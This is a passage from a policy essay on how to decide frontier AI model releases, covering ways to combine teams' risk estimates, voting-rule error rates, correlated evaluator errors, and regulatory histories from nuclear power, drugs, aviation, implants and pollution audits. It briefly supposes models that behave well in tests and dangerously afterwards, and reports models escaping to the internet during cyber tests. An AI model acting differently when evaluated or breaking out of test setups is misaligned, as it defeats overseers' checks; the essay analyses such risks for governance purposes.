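| **Any team may veto** | The pessimistic team objects | No release |
| **Any team may approve** | Two teams approve | Release |

Everyone has the same evidence and the same threshold, but the outcome depends on the rule for combining their estimates. A legislature that sets the threshold but lets someone else choose the rule therefore delegates much of the decision.

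If exactly one of the three teams is right, and each is equally likely to be, then the chance of catastrophe, given what we know, is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. But the pessimistic team's estimate makes up 99% of the total, so the other two have little effect on the mean. Any team that puts the chance above 3 in 1,000 can stop the release by itself, which is close to a veto.

The geometric mean has the opposite fault. If the pessimistic team became certain of catastrophe and the others kept their estimates, the result would be about 1 in 2,150 and the model could still go on sale. A single estimate of zero, such as LeCun's, would make the result zero. The median also ignores how alarmed the pessimists are, since it is the same whether they put the risk at 1 in 100 or at certainty.

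Teams that know the rule can exploit it. A team that wants to stop the model can raise the arithmetic mean by exaggerating the risk, and a team that wants to release it can lower the geometric mean by giving a tiny figure. Exaggeration has less effect on the median, because a team whose estimate is already above or below the median cannot change it by moving that estimate further away.

Which of these rules suits a decision depends on how likely each team is to be right and on how much worse a missed catastrophe would be than a needless ban. The second factor is partly a question of values.

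### The same dispute under each arrangement

The table compares what would happen to the three teams' estimates if different people or bodies had to settle the dispute.

| | Who chooses the rule | Who must prove their case | The losing estimate | How the decision reopens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final judge** | The judge, unless a law fixes the rule | The developer if release needs approval; otherwise the authority | Has no further effect unless the judge publishes or revisits it | When the judge chooses, or when an order expires |
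| **Developer** | The developer | Usually the staff who want a delay | Stays inside the company unless someone discloses it | Whenever the developer chooses |
| **Licensed verifiers** | The government, through the way it licenses and assigns verifiers | The developer, if it needs a pass | Survives if developers must disclose failed checks | At the next audit or after an incident |
| **Several governments** | Each government for itself | Differs from place to place | May be the basis of the law elsewhere | Whenever any of the governments acts |
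| **Public deliberation** | The participants recommend one, and officials accept or reject it | Whoever the participants and officials agree on beforehand | Can appear in the published report | On an agreed review date |

#### A final judge

A final judge could settle the dispute in a day by deciding, without a formula, how likely each team is to be right. Suppose the judge assigns a probability to the pessimists and splits the rest equally between the other two teams. The expected risk then exceeds the threshold if the pessimists get more than about 10%. One conscientious judge might give them 5% and release the model, while another might give them 20% and ban it. Changing the judge could therefore reverse the decision even if nobody had learned anything new.

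The burden of proof depends on the law that creates the judge. Under Jayapal's proposed charters, the company would have to show that a high-risk model was safe, which would be difficult when one of the three teams puts the risk at 1 in 100. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to find a violation, and in the strictest version that team's estimate would count only if the team was the developer or the appointed evaluator.

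Hobbes would let the pessimists keep their opinion but let the sovereign forbid them to teach it. A judge who silenced them would lose the people most likely to notice a mistake. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders offer a better way to treat a losing view, because they lapse unless the secretary of commerce makes a new finding. Lawmakers could make approvals expire too.

#### The developer

A developer can choose the rule for combining risk estimates after seeing them. It may use the median for this model and justify a different rule for the next, and outsiders may never learn that there were three estimates. Publishing the rule before testing would prevent the developer from choosing it to suit the results, but the developer would still choose the teams that produce the estimates.

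Commercial pressure usually puts the burden of proof on employees who want to delay a release, but not always. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a critical ability. Employees who lose the dispute can appeal to the board, and in California they have legal protection if they report serious dangers. The developer can reopen its decision faster than anyone else, but outsiders cannot force it to.

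#### Licensed verifiers

A developer that may choose its verifier will avoid the pessimistic team, so approval from any one team is in effect enough, even if the law contains no such rule. Random assignment would give the model a two in three chance of passing, which is fairer to the public but leaves the outcome to luck. Requiring approval from all three teams would give each team a veto.

The government can get a better result by requiring the developer to submit to all three verifiers and setting the rule for combining their results. The verifiers would then estimate R, while the government would still decide how cautious to be. This costs three times as much as one check, so it suits only the most dangerous models. Regular audits would let a losing team try again with new evidence, if it still had a licence and a client.

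#### Several governments

Suppose three governments each rely on a different team. The one that trusts the pessimists bans the model, and the other two allow it. Since a cyberattack can cross borders, any government can in effect approve the risk for everyone. But if a strict government controls a market that the developer needs, the developer may withhold or change the model everywhere, which would give that government a veto.

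The burden of proof would also vary. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer has to justify its own limit, whereas in Illinois the attorney general has to show that the developer broke a rule.

Letting each government decide for itself best protects a rejected risk estimate, because the estimate can remain the basis of a law somewhere while people find out who was right. It also gives developers the least certainty, since one government can reopen a question that another has settled.

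#### Public deliberation

Citizens are poorly placed to judge which team has the best model of a cyberattack, but they can ask each team what its figure depends on and say how much they would sacrifice to avoid a missed catastrophe. Both answers help in choosing a rule for combining the figures. If citizens recommended the arithmetic mean before the teams reported, nobody could accuse them of picking it to reach a particular result.

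Deliberation probably won't make the teams agree. Koçak and colleagues cite a project in which opposing experts worked together for months and converged very little. The project did help identify the causes and forecasts that divided them, which a citizens' panel could use to decide what evidence to look for at its next review. The chlorine negotiators of the 1990s planned for such a review from the start. For an AI model, the law would have to require officials to hold the review, or the panel's minority could wait indefinitely for it.

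### Decisions that nobody can reopen

A later review helps only if the reviewers can tell what the original decision depended on. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers record what they understand about the system and the case for its safety, what they do not understand, and whether those gaps matter. Tests would check whether they could explain, challenge and revise the case. The proposal responds partly to the growing use of AI to write safety documents, which can look coherent even if no person understands them.

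Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary robot manufacturer that wants an AI system to write its product code. They designed tests for its decision-makers but have not yet tried them, so it is unclear whether the tests would expose a minister or chief executive who had merely signed a report. In the three-team dispute, such a record might show that the judge rejected the pessimists' estimate on the assumption that hospitals repair software flaws quickly. Anyone who later found that they don't would have a specific reason to ask for a new decision.

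Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published for anybody to copy. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. A regulator could therefore use the best estimate of risk for a model that the developer can withdraw, but require the high end of the plausible range to be below the threshold before anyone publishes the weights.

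## How often one judge and several judges make mistakes

Whoever decides on a model's release can make two mistakes: releasing an unsafe model, which may lead to a disaster, and blocking a safe one, which deprives people of its benefits. A fair comparison of one judge with several has to count both, because a judge could avoid the first mistake entirely by approving nothing, or the second by approving everything.

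Suppose that five judges examine each model and vote to approve or reject it, instead of combining numerical estimates as the three teams did. Each judge works independently and is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. The 10% figure is invented, since nobody knows how often real evaluators are wrong, and Britain's AI Security Institute thinks the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. If one judge decides alone, 10% of unsafe models reach the public and 10% of safe ones do not. If all five vote, the result depends on how many must approve.

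### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of a result about majority voting from the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet's work of 1785. The result assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of whether the others are right. Under those assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

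A majority of five is wrong only if at least three judges are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three mistaken judges and five ways to pick four, so the probability is:

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.00856

If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five judges is wrong about 0.86% of the time, roughly one-twelfth of a single judge's error rate. The rate is 2.8% with three judges and about 0.09% with nine. A single judge would have to be wrong less than once in 116 models to match the panel of five.

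This is a strong argument against letting one person decide, but a weaker one against a single authority, because that authority can be a panel that votes by majority. The theorem also doesn't support a plural process whose members combine their decisions in some other way.

### One approval or all five

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes that result from its members' errors. They compared two pure forms. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. In a hierarchy, each level passes a project up only if it approves, so every level has to say yes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees of *n* members in which at least *k* must approve. If each member approves a project with probability *p*, the committee's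 chance of approving it is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of:

C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. In the five-judge case, *p* is 0.1 for an unsafe model and 0.9 for a safe one.

In a polyarchy, where any single approval is enough, an unsafe model passes unless all five judges catch it, so its chance of release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. In a hierarchy, where all five must approve, the chance is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. The hierarchy blocks about 41% of safe models, while the polyarchy blocks 0.001%. Adding judges therefore makes a polyarchy more permissive and a hierarchy stricter.

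Both cases occur in AI governance. If five developers can each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each decides for itself about release, attackers gain that ability as soon as one developer approves. When several governments regulate the same model, the result can go either way, as the three-team dispute showed. Because having several judges can produce the most permissive of these rules or the strictest, a proposal for more judges is incomplete without a rule for combining their decisions.

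### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave the one-approval problem its name. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person acts if they estimate the action's value to be positive. If the true value is negative and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and only one of them had to misjudge the danger for rabbits to be introduced.

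Bostrom and colleagues also give a version with numerical estimates. Suppose an action's true value is −1 and people's estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. They call this in a sense the obverse of the jury theorem. As the group grows, the average estimate tends towards the truth, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it, and the action goes ahead if the highest estimate is above zero.

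Because of the unilateralist's curse, too many unsafe models would reach the public as long as each company could release one on its own judgement, even if every developer were careful, unbiased and public-spirited. Competition also gives AI developers a reason to loosen their rules.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence first, or defer to a law or a vote. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), considers a rule under which only the tallest person may decide. This would remove the curse, and in the five-judge case it would cut the share of unsafe models released from 41% to 10%. Like the authority of Hobbes's arbitrator, the tallest person's authority doesn't depend on wisdom. Hobbes is therefore right that one judge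 can be better than everyone acting on private judgement. But as the draft points out, the rule does nothing about the tallest person's own errors, whereas a majority vote corrects most of them.

The curse also works in reverse when each member can block an action. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. In the five-judge case, giving every judge a veto blocks 41% of the safe models.

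The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of waiting for others to agree. Always following it might have prevented many good things as well as the case of the rabbits. How much this matters for AI depends on how the harm from a mistaken action compares with the benefit lost by mistakenly holding back.

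### What each mistake costs

Suppose that 1 model in 10 is unsafe and that wrongly releasing a model costs 100 times as much as wrongly blocking one. If a wrong block costs 1, the expected cost per model is:

0.1 × 100 × (share of unsafe models released) + 0.9 × 1 × (share of safe models blocked)

For one judge, this is 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.09.

| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Expected cost per model |
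|---|---|---|---|
| **One judge decides** | 10% | 10% | 1.09 |
| **Any one of five may approve** | 41% | 0.001% | 4.10 |
| **Three of five must approve (majority)** | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.093 |
| **Four of five must approve** | 0.046% | 8.1% | 0.078 |
| **All five must approve** | 0.001% | 41% | 0.37 |

Requiring unanimity almost never lets an unsafe model through. But most models are safe, and it blocks so many of them that its mistakes do four times as much harm overall as those of a majority vote. Unanimity is better only when a wrong release does more than about 422 times as much harm as a wrong block. Many people would put the ratio far higher for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and lower for one that could help with petty fraud.

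At a ratio of 100, requiring four approvals is slightly better than either. Before anyone votes, the odds are 9 to 1 that a model is safe. A judge is nine times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one, so each approval multiplies the odds by 9 and each rejection divides them by 9. After a vote of three to two, the odds are 81 to 1 that the model is safe, which is too low to justify release when a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection. After a vote of four to one, they are 6,561 to 1. Four approvals are therefore the best requirement for any ratio between 81 and 6,561. This fits a later finding in *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

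Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it sees are bad, and that, when the two kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as members become more accurate. If each of the five judges were wrong only 1% of the time, a three-to-two vote for approval would put the odds that the system is safe at 891 to 1, so a majority would be enough at a ratio of 100. Better tests could let a regulator relax its voting rule without accepting more risk.

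On these figures, a legislature that requires four approvals out of five treats a wrong release as between 81 and 6,561 times as bad as a wrong block, whether or not it has discussed that ratio. Debating the ratio first and then choosing the rule that follows from it would be more transparent.

The same reasoning may explain the historical record. Letting any one person go ahead is the best of these rules only if wrongly blocking something does more than 81 times as much harm as wrongly releasing it. That could be true of an unpopular scientific idea, which may do great good and can usually do only limited harm, but it is much less plausible for a model that can break into hospital networks.

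### When judges share their mistakes

All these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such reasons common causes, and includes shared evidence, methods and concepts among them.

Suppose that half the time all five judges share one judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority's error rate is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.86%, or 5.4%, more than six times the rate for fully independent judges. With a thousand judges it would still be 5%. The expected loss from majority voting is now 0.59 per model, so going from one judge to five reduces the loss by a little under half, whereas five independent judges would have reduced it by more than nine-tenths.

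Independence can be worth more than skill. If five fully independent judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. That is almost as good as the five half-sharing judges, who are each wrong only 10% of the time. A regulator choosing a fifth evaluator might therefore do better with a slightly weaker team that uses different methods than with another excellent team trained in the same place as the first four.

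Misleading evidence is a harder problem. Suppose that 1 in 10 unsafe models behaves well in tests and dangerously afterwards. Each judge wrongly approves 55% of these deceptive models and 5% of the other unsafe ones, or 10% overall. A majority of five would release 59% of the deceptive models and 0.12% of the others, or 6.0% of unsafe models overall. Adding judges makes the group worse on the deceptive models, because each judge is more likely to be wrong than right about them. A very large panel would release nearly all of them, and its overall error rate would return to 10%, the same as a single judge's. Catching these models requires a better test.

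### How independent AI evaluators are

The best measurements of shared errors concern language models that grade the output of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would have provided as much information as the nine did:

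*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Their majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges. By the same formula, the five half-sharing judges, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, so that hypothetical case is only somewhat worse than the measured one.

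*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten AI judges. Even when they were unanimous, they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

These were language tasks, and people judging a frontier model's safety may share fewer errors, or more. But human evaluators increasingly rely on AI for parts of their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Two evaluators who use the same model to read a developer's records could miss the same thing.

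No comparable measurement appears to exist for the organisations that evaluate frontier models. But there is evidence that they share tests, suppliers, staff and limits on access, any of which could lead several of them to make the same mistake.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint tests by a network of ten government AI safety institutes. In each test, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In a test of safety across ten languages, Singapore ran every test on its own platform and wrote the guide that the other institutes used to label the answers. Kenya later designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but a lead institute ran them. Some members had more independence, and Australia ran its own tests in two of the three exercises. A report from ten institutes may still rest on one or two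 sets of tools. This makes shared errors more likely, but Adan and colleagues do not measure how often the institutes were wrong together.

Sharing a supplier has already caused trouble for several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with the same start-up, Irregular. The companies blamed a mistake in how the tests were set up. Irregular also lists Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. The Record reports that these incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular's mistake made three apparently separate tests fail in the same way, though it did not lead the three companies to the same wrong verdict about safety.

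Few evaluators have worked inside a developer. Charnock and colleagues describe two such assessments, and METR took part in both. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved in the incident. Most other outside evaluators test a model through the developer's interface. If five of them have the same restricted access, all five will miss whatever it doesn't let them examine, even if none depends on the developer for money.

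The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. Repeating the developer's test may catch mistakes in how it was run, but will reproduce any flaw in its design. To get independent judgements from five evaluators, a regulator could ask each to design some of its own tests and submit a verdict before seeing the others'. This would cost more than sharing one set of tests, and small teams might design their tests badly.

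Shared beliefs are harder to deal with than shared tools. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosure and withdrawal from a case can manage financial conflicts of interest, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify, and researchers still need to find out when they sway evaluators. If all five judges came from the cluster of experts who see AI as a controllable tool, they would tend to err by approving unsafe models, whereas five judges from the other cluster would tend to err by blocking safe ones.

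### What the calculations leave out

The five-judge case allows only approval or rejection, but a judge may have seen too little to decide. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. Someone would then have to decide whether such a report counts as a rejection.

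The table also omits time. If each judge needs 30 days, five judges working at once finish in 30 days. In a hierarchy, where each judge waits for the one before, examining a safe model could take 150 days. But a hierarchy requires less work because it stops at the first rejection. On average, an unsafe model would receive 1.1 examinations and a safe one 4.1, compared with five each in a committee. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value if competitors act in the meantime. If a model is already in use, delay could instead prolong any danger it poses.

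The voting rule may also change how judges vote. Suppose all five must approve, and one judge's tests suggest the model is unsafe. She may reason that her veto matters only if the other four have approved. The odds would then be 6,561 to 1 that the model is safe, so at a cost ratio of 100 she should approve it despite her own tests. Bostrom and colleagues suggest this kind of reasoning to people who could each block an action alone, and it makes sense if the others are voting on their own evidence. But if all five reason this way, nobody's evidence counts and every model passes. Sah and Stiglitz find that, under simple conditions, members will vote as their evidence suggests, but their analysis covers only members whose votes depend on evidence. Developers also act strategically, for instance by shopping for a lenient verifier.

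The largest omission from these models is disagreement about what counts as safe. The jury theorem assumes that a correct answer exists, and Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members share values and differ only in judgement. But judges who agree on R, the estimated risk, can still split three to two because they disagree about T, the highest acceptable risk. Adding judges might make the vote more representative of the public, but it would not bring the panel closer to a correct limit.

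The calculations therefore support using several independent judges to estimate a model's risk, R, but they don't show who should choose the limit, T. The error rates depend on T, because a model counts as unsafe only when its risk exceeds that limit. Two panels could each be wrong 0.86% of the time and still release different models if they judged models against different limits.

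## What other industries show about who should judge safety

A panel of judges can be trusted only as far as its members have reasons to tell the truth. Nuclear power, medicines, aircraft, medical implants and factory pollution have all had judges with reasons to be too lenient or too slow, and official inquiries or researchers have documented what happened.

### A regulator that promoted its own industry

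From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether those plants were safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety decisions.

The two jobs came into conflict within two years, when a group of companies applied to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert safety committee reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. According to the NRC's history of the period, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking while his agency was still reviewing the application. In August 1956 the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. One of the majority said they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about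 safety, but that waiting might delay an important programme. When the governor of Michigan asked for the safety committee's report, the AEC refused.

Two of Fermi 1's 103 fuel assemblies later melted in an accident. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, say the accident did not seriously test the reactor's other layers of protection. The accident therefore doesn't prove that the permit was a mistake. The commissioners relaxed their usual standard for a project they wanted to succeed, which is more damaging evidence.

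Congressional staff considered splitting the Atomic Energy Commission at the time but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the safety committee's reports public and required hearings on every reactor.

Publicity did not change the AEC's priorities. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed a good deal from a real reactor, so the test suggested a possible fault but did not prove one. The AEC, which was under pressure to issue licences faster and was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor, withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

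The AEC was slow as well as lenient. According to Longstreth and colleagues, its licensing and inspection work grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The NRC recounts that by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and the two successor agencies opened the following January. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) gives a full account.

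The split did not immediately produce an independent regulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". The NRC then became much stricter and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1994 study paid for by utilities, which had an interest in the result, 41% of the plant employees surveyed said that the NRC had retaliated when they did not do as it asked. In 1997, Congress's auditors made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining safety at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the agency looked "both captured and capricious" to Congress.

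A regulator can also lose its independence to politicians. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. The change was a good one. The system introduced in 2000 ranked problems by their importance to safety, and both the industry and a prominent critic praised it. But the same threat could have forced a bad change. In January 2025, on Congress's instructions, the NRC revised its mission statement to include "enabling" the use of nuclear technology, which restored part of the AEC's old purpose. The same year, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and fired one of its commissioners. Even Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors built, warn that too much restructuring could make the public lose trust in the industry.

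### Drug approval and the cost of delay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States, but it has no duty to promote the drug industry. In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete. Reports of nerve damage in British patients made her more suspicious, and she continued to withhold approval even though the company complained to her superiors.

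In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors for trials. Kelsey had asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe, which it could not supply, though she had not predicted the birth defects.

In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. If the agency did nothing, the drug stayed off the market.

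This made delay more common. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since the reform, and that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that new drugs had also become rarer in other countries. But there is good reason to expect an agency like the FDA to be too slow. People can identify a child harmed by an approved drug, but not most of the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

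Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to meet deadlines. Review times roughly halved within a decade. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data. These fees are less corrupting than those paid to an auditor, because a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its money to a rival agency, but the industry helps negotiate the deadlines.

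### Boeing's employees as the regulator's deputies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers carry out some of its checks. The FAA used to appoint the Boeing engineers who did this work. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers, while the FAA supervised the arrangement as a whole.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that the FAA's specialists understood the change.

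In its final report of September 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 survey inside Boeing in which 39% of the deputised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging, so the agency's leniency did not come only from its deputies.

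After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's original certification, so many countries had in effect depended on one agency's judgment, but they could still ground the aircraft themselves once they stopped trusting that judgment.

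A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each Boeing engineer who acts on its behalf and forbids Boeing's managers from interfering with these engineers' work, but Boeing still employs them.

### Private certifiers and the PIP breast implants

European law has private firms certify many medical devices. Governments designate these firms, and each manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, and then secretly filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants.

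The certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, according to the EU's Court of Justice. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. The French medicines regulator exposed the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. Under the rules of the time, a certifier could therefore approve a device without ever examining it, even though this was the check patients most needed. The effect of the certifier's fee is less clear, because a certifier with no financial interest would also have missed the fraud if it had announced every visit.

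American inspectors had visited PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell a different implant, filled with salt water, in the United States. They found serious manufacturing faults, and the FDA sent PIP a warning letter. PIP had not chosen these inspectors, though the comparison is only rough because the products differed.

The EU now requires surprise visits and vets certifiers more strictly, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The stricter vetting left too few certifiers for the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028 to avoid a shortage of medical devices.

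### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these histories lets us separate the effect of who pays the judge from everything else that went wrong, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how factories got their environmental audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

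Since 1996, the more polluting factories had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements for a typical factory in the study cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

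The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
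4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of factories that were under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it)** | 73% | 39% |
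| **Independent readings in the same range** | 19% | 14% |
| **Excess of readings reported as legal over those that independent checks found legal, all pollutants** | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| **Average under-reporting, all pollutants** | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but independent engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

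In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the reduction, and limiting their influence lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

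Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator warned a factory of closure or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits gave a factory a reason to clean up if it expected the regulator to act on them.

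The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

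There is similar evidence from finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that assessed the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over to AI most easily, since it depends on who can reward or dismiss the judge, whatever the judge is examining. The American laws that forbid paying AI auditors by result still let developers choose their auditors. Gujarat's old system was stricter in some respects, and its auditors still falsified reports. The AEC's conflict could also recur. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, but it houses the federal centre that tests AI models and issued the order against Fable 5.

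Gujarat's solution is harder to apply to AI. There, a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the results. A second team can repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Repeated checks also work better when there are many audits. If each report has a 20% chance of an independent check, an auditor who files ten false reports has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked, while an auditor who files two has a 36% chance. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator would have to repeat most or all of the audits.

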